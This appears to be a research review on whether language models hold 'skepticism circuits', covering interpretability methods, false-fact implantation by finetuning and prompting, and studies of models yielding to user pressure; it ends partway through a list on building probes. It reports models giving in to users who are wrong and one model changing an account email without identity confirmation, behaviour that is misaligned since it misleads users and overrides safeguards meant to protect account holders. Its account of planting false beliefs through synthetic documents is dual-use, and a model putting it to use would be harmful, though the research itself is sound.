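# Searching for skepticism circuits in language models

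## What is meant by a skepticism circuit?

A skepticism circuit is a hypothetical set of connected parts inside a language model that would make the model less confident in less plausible claims. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by working out what their parts compute. No published work appears to report such a circuit. Several groups have studied pieces of it, but whether those pieces are connected is an open question. The answer has some practical importance because language models take in a lot of text written by others, and some of it is wrong.

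A set of sentences from cognitive science shows what the mechanism would have to do. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 event descriptions, each with several endings. In one, somebody chills a drink using ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". Ice is probable, snow is improbable but possible, fire is impossible, and "yesterday" is inconceivable because it wouldn't make sense in any imaginable world. Fifty people rated how likely such events were on a slider from 0 to 100. The average ratings across all items were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones.

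Suppose a user tells a language model that a friend chilled a drink with ice, or that a friend chilled it with fire. To accept the first claim and question the second, the model would have to process them differently. The hypothesis is that an identifiable part of the model distinguishes claims to accept from claims to question, and that it does so for claims in general.

### The parts of a model

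A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer takes input from this stream and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A "component" is an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

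A circuit is a set of connected components in a model that together produce a given behaviour. It can be a tiny fraction of the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found that about 3,000 of the 527,743 possible connections between components in the small model Qwen2.5-3B carried most of the signal behind its inflated confidence scores.

The two main tools for this kind of search are linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as plausibility, from a model's activations (the numbers inside it while it processes a text). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes.

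Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can take a network apart and work out what each part does, or they can start with a human concept and look for parts that match it. Searching for a skepticism circuit is the second approach, and the network may not process skepticism separately from other things.

### What plausibility is not

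Plausibility is how well a claim fits what is generally known about the world, before anyone weighs evidence for that particular claim. At least four other properties correlate with it and are easy to measure instead by mistake.

A skepticism circuit would sometimes push a model away from the truth, because some true claims are more surprising than false ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which one of the true statements was that in Malaysia, when a man goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes with him. One of the false statements was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies, a claim that could pass in a textbook. A skepticism circuit ought to lower confidence more for the claim about Malaysia. A collection of true and false statements therefore cannot by itself test for the circuit.

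Token probability, the probability a model gives to the next word or word piece, differs from plausibility in another way. People gave Hu and colleagues' impossible and inconceivable events almost the same rating, near zero, with no statistically reliable difference, but language models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families gave the inconceivable endings clearly lower probabilities. Word frequency also affects token probability. For example, "an airfryer" may get a lower probability than "an oven" because people write about airfryers less often. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations in models above a certain size often distinguish such categories better than sentence probability does, so there is at least something other than word statistics to look for.

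People also judge a statement as truer when it is familiar from an earlier encounter, an effect that *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes as robust from the age of 5 to 80. The effect extends to highly implausible statements, according to earlier work reviewed by Bowes and Fazio (2026) in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* Repetition makes a claim more familiar without changing how well it fits the world. Language models differ in how they respond to it. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, put one statement into each of five simulated social media feeds and then asked the model to rate it alongside statements it had not seen. Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statements as truer, and the increase was specific to truth. Qwen2.5-7B also raised its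 ratings of importance, interest and sentiment, which looks more like a general preference for familiar statements. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change.

A model can soften its wording without changing its position, so hedging is a poor substitute for skepticism, though probably the most tempting one because it is easy to count. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found that Qwen2.5-7B softened its tone but held its position when users voiced doubt about climate science. Counting words such as "might" and "perhaps" could wrongly suggest growing doubt in such a case. (Cheon's "skepticism signal" is the model's representation of the user's doubt, not the model's own low confidence in a claim.) A similar problem arises when researchers intervene inside a model. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, amplified a small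 set of features tied to doubt. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. When asked whether someone could start a fire using kindling, the model went from "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire". The verb is weaker, but it is hard to say that the model now treats the event as less likely.

### Confidence in a claim and confidence in an answer

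Claim confidence is how likely a model takes a claim from a user or a document to be true. Own-answer confidence is how likely the model takes its own answer to be correct. If a user says that fire chilled the drink and the model replies that this cannot have happened, claim confidence is low and own-answer confidence may be very high. Because the two can move in opposite directions, findings about one may not apply to the other.

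Most experiments on confidence concern the model's own answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, a model receives a question and its own earlier answer, then chooses one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Zhao and colleagues used a similar two-step procedure with a score from 0 to 99.

One of their control experiments is still relevant to skepticism. When asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, Qwen2.5-3B had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with other answers, as though the model had given them, including the correct "politician", the wrong but reasonable "priest", and the unrelated "board game". They did this for many questions and measured the gap between the model's logits for high and low confidence scores. Compared with the original wrong answer, the gap shrank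 by an average of 8.50 for correct answers, 7.71 for reasonable wrong ones and 8.68 for unrelated ones. If the circuit graded answers by plausibility, the change should have been very different for correct and unrelated answers. Whatever the circuit does for the model's own answers, it does not look like a skepticism circuit, though the control covers only one model and one set of questions.

### The hypothesis as a chain

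Written out, the hypothesis has four stages:

claim → internal estimate of plausibility → internal confidence in the claim → response

Each arrow is a separate causal claim that can fail on its own. A model might represent plausibility well but not use it when it responds. Something close to this may happen with documents. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models counterfactual medical evidence, some of it about interventions that strongly contradict prior knowledge. With that evidence in the prompt, the probabilities of the models' answers no longer separated benign interventions from strongly implausible ones. Yet the models sometimes recognised the implausibility in their written reasoning, most often when the intervention was not medical at all. In those cases, they seem to have estimated plausibility without using the estimate in their answers. The models may also have understood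 the task as reporting what the document supports, in which case the lack of separation is weak evidence about what they would accept as true.

The last arrow poses a separate problem because the form of the response matters so much. Mazzaccara and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-4B short stories that left a question open, such as which of two remaining boxes holds a pencil. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these stories when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option of saying "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. The scores would suggest that the model has almost no capacity for doubt, while the verbal answers would suggest that it is fairly careful.

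### What a component must do to qualify

A component of a skepticism circuit has to respond to plausibility in degrees. If it is inactive for ice and equally active for snow and fire, it detects only that something is odd. The "yesterday" version is harder to interpret. People rated inconceivable events about as unlikely as impossible ones, but when Hu and colleagues asked another group to sort the descriptions, they labeled the inconceivable items nonsense in 83% of responses. A component that responds only to "yesterday" may well be detecting malformed meaning, which is a reason to test with ice, snow and fire and to keep "yesterday" as a control.

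Strengthening the component must also make the model less confident in implausible claims, and removing it must make the model more confident in them. Without these effects, a researcher has shown only that plausibility can be read from the component.

The effect also has to hold across subjects, so testing one is not enough. When a skeptical user pressured Llama-3.1-8B in Cheon's experiment, the model asserted the scientific consensus more strongly when rebutting climate myths (a rise of 0.133 on a measure of assertive wording) and less strongly when rebutting vaccine myths (a fall of 0.050). The experiment varied the user's doubt, not the plausibility of the claim, but an effect that reverses between climate and vaccines would not count as general skepticism.

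Finally, the intervention should leave the model's other abilities intact, because enough damage to a network will change its confidence along with everything else. Zhao and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem by measuring the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence logits, since an intervention that merely disrupts the model could lower the high-confidence logits without making the model any less sure. The requirement is hard to meet in full because neurons and attention heads often serve several purposes at once, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Removing one that contributes to doubt will usually disturb something else, so the change in claim confidence should be large relative to the disruption of other abilities.

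### Offset and slope

A component can pass some of these tests without being a skepticism circuit. For example, one might make the model slightly more doubtful of every claim, including the one about ice. Removing it would raise the model's confidence in the fire claim, so a researcher who tested only implausible claims might mistake it for a skepticism circuit.

A simple formula separates the cases. Let L be the model's confidence in a claim, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), and let i be how implausible the claim is, counting from zero for a wholly ordinary one. Then

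L = a − b × i

where a is the offset, the confidence that an ordinary claim receives, and b is the slope, the amount of confidence lost for each step of implausibility. A component that adds the same doubt to every claim changes a. A component that sets how steeply confidence falls changes b, and only this fits the hypothesis.

The table gives an invented example. It uses the average human ratings as an intact model's confidence, then shows the result of removing a component that subtracts one unit of log-odds from every claim, and the result of halving the slope.

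| Drink chilled with | Intact model | Without the offset component | With half the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| snow | 46% | 69% | 76% |
| fire | 5% | 13% | 44% |

Halving the slope doesn't change the ice claim and changes the fire claim the most. Removing the offset component shifts all three claims by the same amount in log-odds, but the snow claim rises by 23 percentage points and the others by 5 and 8. A reader who sees only the percentages could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the component responds to plausibility.

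Psychologists have met this problem in people. Repetition raises belief most for ambiguous statements and less for very plausible or very implausible ones, so its effect appears to depend on plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, fitted four models to two sets of data. In the best model, repetition adds a constant amount on an unbounded scale underlying the judgments. This model had a posterior probability of 0.982 for one data set and 0.996 for the other. The apparent dependence came from compressing that scale into the range from 0 to 1. Their scale was the probit, which is closely related to log-odds, but they also show that a constant effect in probits becomes larger at the extremes when converted to log-odds. A claim to have found a slope should therefore be tested on more than one scale.

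Bouleimen and colleagues separate the two quantities for language models, with repetition as the manipulation. Their equation is

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

where r is a statement's average truth rating when the model has not seen it before, r′ is its rating after repetition, and 4 is the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. A negative tilt means that repetition lifts low-rated statements more than high-rated ones, and so flattens the slope. Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B all showed a positive offset and a negative tilt on truth, while neither quantity was significant for GPT-5-nano. Part of that tilt could be the scale again, because a statement already rated near 7 has little room to rise.

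Mazzaccara and colleagues provide the closest evidence of a slope inside a model. They set 20 doubt features in Qwen3-4B to fixed values and multiplied these by up to five while the model answered questions about probable events and improbable ones, such as chopping a carrot with a sword. Answers about improbable events became less certain with every increase, while answers about probable events shifted slightly at first and then stopped changing. A slope would produce this pattern, but an equal effect on every question could also produce it, because another model sorted the answers into a few verbal grades of certainty and the probable events may have started further from the boundary between grades. The result also concerns the model's own answers, not its acceptance of someone else's claim.

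### Three rival accounts

Suppose a model doubts the fire claim more than the snow claim, and the snow claim more than the ice claim. At least three kinds of mechanism could produce this.

The model might have a dedicated circuit that takes in an estimate of plausibility and lowers confidence to match. Mazzaccara and colleagues describe a roughly similar arrangement for open questions in Qwen3-4B. Many shared features support certainty as the default, and a small group of special features overrides it. When they suppressed the top 20 doubt features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to zero, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing. However, their stories lacked information and contained nothing implausible, so the results don't show whether the same override responds to a drink chilled with fire. If the model does have a dedicated skepticism circuit,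 it should be possible to switch off the doubt without affecting the model's knowledge of fire and drinks.

Doubt could instead be a by-product of fact recall. The model would retrieve what it has learned about fire and cooling, find weak or conflicting support, and end up with low confidence, with no separate step that computes skepticism. Zhao and colleagues cite Teplica and colleagues (2025), who argue similarly that a model's actual uncertainty arises largely in the same parts of the network that support factual accuracy. If this account is right, nobody could remove the doubt without also damaging recall. The Malaysian example helps to distinguish the accounts. If doubt is only failed recall, a model that has stored that fact should accept it with no drop in confidence, whereas a dedicated circuit would still lower the model's confidence, even if the model accepted the fact in the end.

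The model may instead have no common part and rely on many overlapping heuristics, such as one for rare pairings of verb and object, another for the wording of miracle cures, and another for numbers that are far too large. Sharkey and colleagues give examples of networks that reach human levels of performance in unexpected ways, including image models that identify elephants by the texture of their hide and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Enough such shortcuts could produce doubt that rises smoothly with implausibility in every subject tested. The model's behavior would then be indistinguishable from that of a model with a dedicated circuit. Removing any one component would affect only a few kinds of claim, but a researcher who tested only those kinds could wrongly conclude that they had found a skepticism circuit.

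## Do language models respond with more doubt to less plausible claims?

They often do, at least when the difference in plausibility is large. It is harder to convince a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law than that a golfer turned down a contract. Models also correct users more often when a question assumes that a party leader did something odd, such as singing karaoke at a rival party's conference, than when it assumes that the leader gave a speech there. It is less clear how doubt changes as claims become less plausible, because most experiments record only whether the model accepted or rejected a claim, not how confident it was.

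### False facts of varying plausibility

The most detailed evidence comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). In *Believe It or Not*, they tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time, and then measured how far the model treated each as true. They sorted the facts into four grades.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad's regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
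| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The grades are rough, since the egregious group includes both the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and the claim that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, which many people who don't bake would accept. The grades also mix plausibility with the amount of contrary text in the training data. That data presumably includes many recipes that give 350°F, so a model could resist 450°F because it has memorized the right number, without rating 450°F as implausible.

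For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried to instill the fact in the model in three ways. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) asserting the fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For model editing, they used an algorithm called AlphaEdit, which directly changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a subject. For finetuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

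Prompting is the closest of these to the situation where a skepticism circuit would matter, because the claim appears in a text and the model can accept or question it. Finetuning makes the claim part of the model's own knowledge, so any doubt about the source would have to act during training, by making the claim harder to learn.

### Where the false facts held and where they failed

The researchers checked whether the model would use a false fact without being asked about it. For example, after learning that cakes should be baked at 450°F, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Model editing mostly failed. Prompting and finetuning succeeded for most facts,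 but in practical tasks such as writing the code, they worked much less well for the egregious facts.

They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, or having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. The model often abandoned false facts that it had been given in a prompt. One prompted model said that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections, by 52% to 48%. When asked what was false in its answer, it replied that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59% against. It had repeated the false claim even though it could still recall the correct result, so a model's acceptance of a claim in conversation can be a poor guide to its claim confidence.

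Most finetuned facts survived the same treatment, except the egregious ones. Even with those, the doubt depended on the question. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A mechanism that always lowered confidence in implausible claims should have affected both answers. Something in the request for criticism may have to trigger the doubt.

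Plausibility also affected how easily models came to believe a false fact. Models usually began to believe false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and additional documents increased belief most for the egregious ones. One egregious claim was that programmers customarily mark code with an "ignore below" comment, which reviewers then obey. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when Slocum and colleagues trained on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps. For more plausible facts, they could cut the number of documents substantially with little loss of belief.

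In one variation, the researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that it was meant to make language models believe something false. In one version they also listed the false parts. These warnings reduced belief in the egregious facts and had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly, the model could easily recognise that the documents were untrustworthy, but during training it either didn't apply that judgment or applied it only to claims that were already hard to accept. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed also made little difference.

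Qwen3-32B is trained to reason at length before answering, but longer reasoning barely changed its belief in six implanted facts, even when it was instructed to look for contradictions. The model switched sides in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and away from the truth on more plausible ones, as one would expect if its reasoning followed plausibility.

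### What the truth probes picked up

Behaviour can't fully distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that plays along, so Slocum and colleagues also looked at activations. They trained linear probes at layer 35 of the 70B model to separate true statements from false ones, using 200 statements that put real things in a right or wrong category, such as calling a Colombian airline a company or a plant. They then applied the probes to the implanted facts. They counted a fact as believed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

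By this measure, both prompting and finetuning worked for most facts, but again not for the most egregious ones. The result for prompting is hard to reconcile with the fact that the model often abandoned prompted facts when questioned. One explanation is that a truth probe partly detects which answer is correct given the present text, not only what the model would defend after reflection. A probe trained to measure claim confidence could have the same fault.

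In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes on layer 15 activations, using these 40 facts and 20 true facts they had not implanted. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested on statements about the remaining one. Training these "adversarial" probes searches for any single direction that separates the implanted falsehoods from the truths. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all those from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from shortly before it.

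This looks like a trace of doubt that fades as claims become more plausible, though there are other explanations. The researchers broke one of the probes into sparse autoencoder features. Some responded to false statements, including one for conspiracy theories. Another responded to impossible "what if" scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and others to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have responded to the documents' style. Including implanted true facts in the training set guards against some of this. When the researchers left those out, the probes detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, so finetuning evidently leaves traces unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve an implanted fact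 just because the fact can be told apart from genuine knowledge.

### Two ways to measure plausibility, with different results

Before implanting any of the 24 false facts, the researchers measured how plausible each one was to the model, using two methods described in an appendix to the study. In the first, the model rated each fact on a scale from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). In the second, the model answered multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and the researchers recorded the log-probability of the false option.

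The ratings only weakly predicted how well finetuning would work. The log-probabilities predicted it fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts in most of the tests (r² near 0.6), although 24 facts is a small sample.

A model's internal estimate of plausibility may be better than its stated one, but the two methods also measure different things. The rating scale runs from plausibility at one end to truth at the other, so it is unclear what a 7 should mean. The multiple-choice question pairs a false claim with the true one, and a low score can mean either that the false claim is implausible or that the model has learned the right answer well. A model that has learned that Kansas voters defeated the amendment will give the false outcome a low probability, even though that outcome is plausible.

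A search for a skepticism circuit must distinguish plausibility from recall, because a component that follows the multiple-choice measure might only be recalling facts. Human ratings from people who don't know the answer would help, as would the modal difference vectors of Lepori and colleagues, which are directions in a model's activations that separate probable, improbable and impossible events. A researcher who used only the model's own ratings could miss a real effect, but relying on log-probabilities alone could lead them to mistake recall for skepticism.

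### False assumptions in a user's question

The implanting experiments compare facts that differ in subject, familiarity and much else. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, where every claim is false and the main difference is how likely the event sounds. They asked models questions in German that presupposed, or took for granted, an event that had not happened. For example, "Did the audience applaud after he gave a speech at the CDU conference?" presupposes that he gave the speech.

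Each question was about a leading politician from one German party at another party's conference. In the more likely version, the politician did something normal, such as giving a speech. In the less likely version, they did something odd, such as singing karaoke or putting on a magic show. The researchers combined these two versions with 23 words or constructions that carry presuppositions, three sentence types and eight pairings of parties, which gave 1,104 questions. They asked every model each question three times, and annotators judged whether the model had rejected the assumption, accepted it or given an unclear answer.

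GPT-4o rejected 84% of the false assumptions, Llama-3-8B 16% and Mistral-7B-v0.3 2%. (The paper's text gives 50% for Llama, but that is the share of assumptions Llama accepted. The tables give a rejection rate of 15.55%.) All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

| Model | Scenario | Accepted | Unclear | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | likelier | 18.1% | 8.2% | 73.7% |
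| GPT-4o | less likely | 1.9% | 3.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | likelier | 57.5% | 31.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | less likely | 42.6% | 37.7% | 19.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama both rejected less plausible scenarios more often. The log-odds of rejection rose by about 1.8 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama, so GPT-4o's larger response isn't just an artifact of comparing percentages. Mistral accepted almost everything, and Sieker and colleagues excluded it from this analysis because it showed little sensitivity to any of the factors.

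GPT-4o sometimes gave implausibility as its reason. When asked about a speech by the Social Democrat Lars Klingbeil at the conference of the rival CDU, it replied that he had given no such speech and that it would be unusual for a leading politician to give one. This explanation fits the pattern in the rejection rates, though it doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

The rejection rate also varied with the parties involved. GPT-4o rejected about 91% of the assumptions that involved the far-right AfD, 83% of those that paired the Social Democrats with the CDU, and 70% of those that paired the Social Democrats with Die Linke, a party further to the left. Plausibility could again explain this, because other German parties avoid working with the AfD, but GPT-4o could also be more careful whenever the AfD comes up. A search for a skepticism circuit would face the same ambiguity on any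 subject where developers have trained a model to be cautious.

### Is the response graded?

Across many claims, doubt rises with implausibility, and the rise seems gradual. The multiple-choice measure predicted success across 24 facts, and GPT-4o's rejection rates changed with both the activity and the parties. But the share of rejections would also rise gradually if a model accepted or rejected each claim outright, and small differences in wording changed how implausible a claim had to be before the model rejected it.

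The unclear answers to the German questions are weak evidence that doubt is graded within a single answer. If it is, unclear answers should be most common between acceptance and rejection. As the scenarios became stranger, unclear answers increased in Llama, which mostly accepted the assumptions, and decreased in GPT-4o, which mostly rejected them. These trends fit a gradual shift from acceptance through vagueness to rejection, but the unclear category also includes irrelevant and nonsensical replies.

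Warnings and criticism weakened belief in the egregious facts but barely changed belief in the others. This could happen if doubt began only above some level of implausibility, or if warnings and criticism lowered every belief by the same amount in log-odds. For example, a drop of two units of log-odds would lower a belief of 99% only to 93%, but a belief of 60% to 17%.

Language models resist stranger claims more, but it is still unclear whether an individual model's confidence falls smoothly as a claim becomes less plausible. Researchers could test this by giving a model versions of a claim that vary in plausibility, as with the drink chilled by ice, snow or fire, and measuring the difference between the logits for "true" and "false" for each version. A circuit search would need this continuous measurement anyway, since a component that lowers confidence from 95% to 70% would not change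 the number of rejections.

### When the surprising claim is true

News from after a model's training data ended can be both surprising and true, like the claim about jail in Malaysia. For their most plausible grade of false facts, Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they didn't happen. The false versions seemed more plausible because the real events tended to be surprising. Before any were implanted, Llama 3.3 70B already tended to favour the false versions when it answered, although in the open-ended test it declined to answer half of the time because the events were after its cutoff.

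Nobody had told the model that the regime had fallen, so it made a bad guess rather than refusing to believe a report. Still, the guess shows that if a user reported the fall, the model would start from the view that the regime had probably not fallen, and a strong skepticism circuit would push it further towards error. Without outside evidence, such as a search result, the model might be unable to distinguish this true report from an equally plausible false rumour.

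This is also why facts from after the training cutoff are useful in a search for skepticism circuits. The model can't have stored the answer, so any doubt in its response must come from general knowledge of how such events usually go. With the cake temperature, a researcher can never quite rule out that the model has memorized the recipe.

### What pressure from the user adds

A user who makes a claim to a model may insist on it. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested how well models distinguish a user who is right from one who is wrong. They call this ability epistemic vigilance, a term from research on how people avoid being misinformed by others.

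The experiment covered seven models: GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, and Ministral 3 in three sizes. Each model was tested on exam-style questions that it consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered wrongly, up to 150 of each. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model's answer was correct, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a textbook, but never gave an argument.

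The researchers describe the results with two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, F the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong, and z the function that converts a proportion into units of a standard normal distribution. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates good corrections from bad ones. The bias c measures how strongly it tends to resist corrections of either kind, and a negative value means that it gives in easily. The bias resembles the offset in the formula for skepticism. Sensitivity is a little like the slope, except that it concerns whether the user is right rather than whether the claim is plausible.

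When the user was wrong, the two GPT-6 models gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations, the Ministral models in 53% to 81%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. Only the GPT-6 models separated the two kinds of user well, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek and the Ministral models had d′ below 0.9, and Llama gave in so often that the researchers could not estimate its d′ reliably.

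Slocum and colleagues implanted their facts in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. In their experiments, a convincing prompt often failed to produce a belief that lasted through questioning, whereas here a bare contradiction made the model change its answer almost every time. Much of this yielding is most likely compliance. A researcher who measured Llama's confidence in claims only by whether it adopts a user's claim would conclude that it lacks the doubt it shows elsewhere.

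When users cited a textbook that the model could not check, bias was lower in five of the seven models than when users simply disagreed. Sensitivity also fell in DeepSeek and the three Ministral models. This is surprising because users who were right cited real textbooks and users who were wrong cited invented ones, which should have made them easier to tell apart. In these four models, a citation therefore did more than raise trust in every claim equally. More forceful wording made only Ministral 14B more likely to give in, and it made both GPT-6 models less likely to do so.

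An instruction to change an answer only for reasons that survive a second check mostly made models less likely to change their answers, whether or not the user was right. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced Llama's acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%. These rates imply that c rose by nearly three units and d′ by about half a unit, though estimates from rates so close to 100% are rough. The drop in concessions to wrong users, taken alone, would look like a large gain in skepticism.

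Whether a model yielded in conversation also didn't predict what it did when it could act. In another experiment, Basta and colleagues had each model work as a customer-support agent that could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B made it without confirmation in 58 of 672, mostly after the user had claimed authority. Llama's result suggests that a model can follow an explicit rule with a checkable condition even when it doesn't generally doubt what users say. That is helpful for safety but is little evidence of skepticism towards claims.

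Pressure can also come from a user who doubts something true. Cheon tested three small models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. On climate, strong skepticism nearly tripled how much Llama-3.1-8B used wording that asserts the consensus, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the study's scale, while concern had almost no effect. In a separate test, however, Llama stated established facts less firmly and rebutted myths more firmly as pressure grew over five turns. Even within one subject, then, the effect depended on whether the user was questioning a fact or asserting a falsehood.

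Mistral-7B hardly reacted to a single skeptical message. Linear probes separated neutral from strongly skeptical users perfectly in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B but reached only 72% in Mistral, which led Cheon to argue that Mistral kept its position because it barely detected the user's doubt. After five turns, Mistral began to react too. Similarly, a model that ignores an implausible claim in a prompt may have classified it as false or may not have processed it as a claim.

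Neither study varied how plausible the user's claim was, so it is unknown whether pressure weakens doubt equally for all claims or mostly for implausible ones. Until a study varies both plausibility and pressure, it would be best to search for a skepticism circuit using neutrally worded claims, with no user insisting on them. Otherwise, researchers could easily mistake a component that responds to being contradicted for one that responds to implausibility.

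## Do models represent plausibility separately from how likely the words are?

Models largely do represent plausibility separately from how likely the words are, at least when they have more than about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their activations contain directions that sort events by plausibility even when the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence describing the less plausible event. It is less clear whether these directions differ from a direction for truth. There also seem to be several of them, whereas the skepticism circuit hypothesis assumes a single scale.

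### Where sentence probability goes wrong

Summing the log-probabilities a model assigns to a sentence's tokens gives a score for the whole sentence. People mostly describe things that could happen, so this score might seem a reasonable measure of plausibility.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested language models on pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. In 128 pairs, swapping the roles usually made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Five models gave the plausible version the higher score in 93% to 98% of the first group but 74% to 84% of the second. Average human ratings favoured the plausible version in 100% of the first group and 95% of the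 second.

Such pairs make the measure look better than it is because both sentences contain the same words. Across different sentences, the models' scores depend more on the choice of words than on the event. The scores for the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence had correlations between 0.57 and 0.95, so a sentence with a high score usually still scored high when its nouns were swapped, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". People's ratings of the two versions had a weak negative correlation. Replacing words with synonyms also changed the models' scores a lot. For pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", Kauf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for people and at most 0.56 for the models.

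*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give a possible sentence a higher probability than an impossible one whose words are more closely associated. For example, a car could get a parking ticket from an explorer, though this would be odd, but it couldn't get one from a brake, even though brakes are more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, the models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin. They did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to cars, such as "stamp".

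No model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, rose above chance on the hardest comparison at any stage of training, although performance on the other comparisons improved. All the impossible sentences described an object doing something only a living thing can do, so the result may not extend to other kinds of impossibility, such as chilling a drink with fire.

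These findings seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose models gave lower average probabilities to each less plausible category. But Hu and colleagues didn't design their items to make association favour the impossible ending. They also tested a model that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and its probabilities did not separate the four categories. Neural models' probabilities therefore contain some information about plausibility, mixed with word frequency, sentence length and association. Kauf and colleagues point out that they are also distorted because people write about unusual events and leave ordinary ones unmentioned.

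### Building a probe

If a model holds a cleaner estimate of plausibility than its probabilities suggest, a probe might find it. The simplest kind takes five steps.

1. Collect pairs of sentences that differ in plausibility and as little else as possible.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the residual stream at one token and one layer. The usual choice is the final full stop, because attention heads can bring information from the whole sentence there.
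3. Subtract the implausible sentence's activation from the plausible one's, for every pair.
4. Average the differences to get a direction.
5. Test the direction on new sentences, preferably from a data set that somebody else wrote for another purpose.

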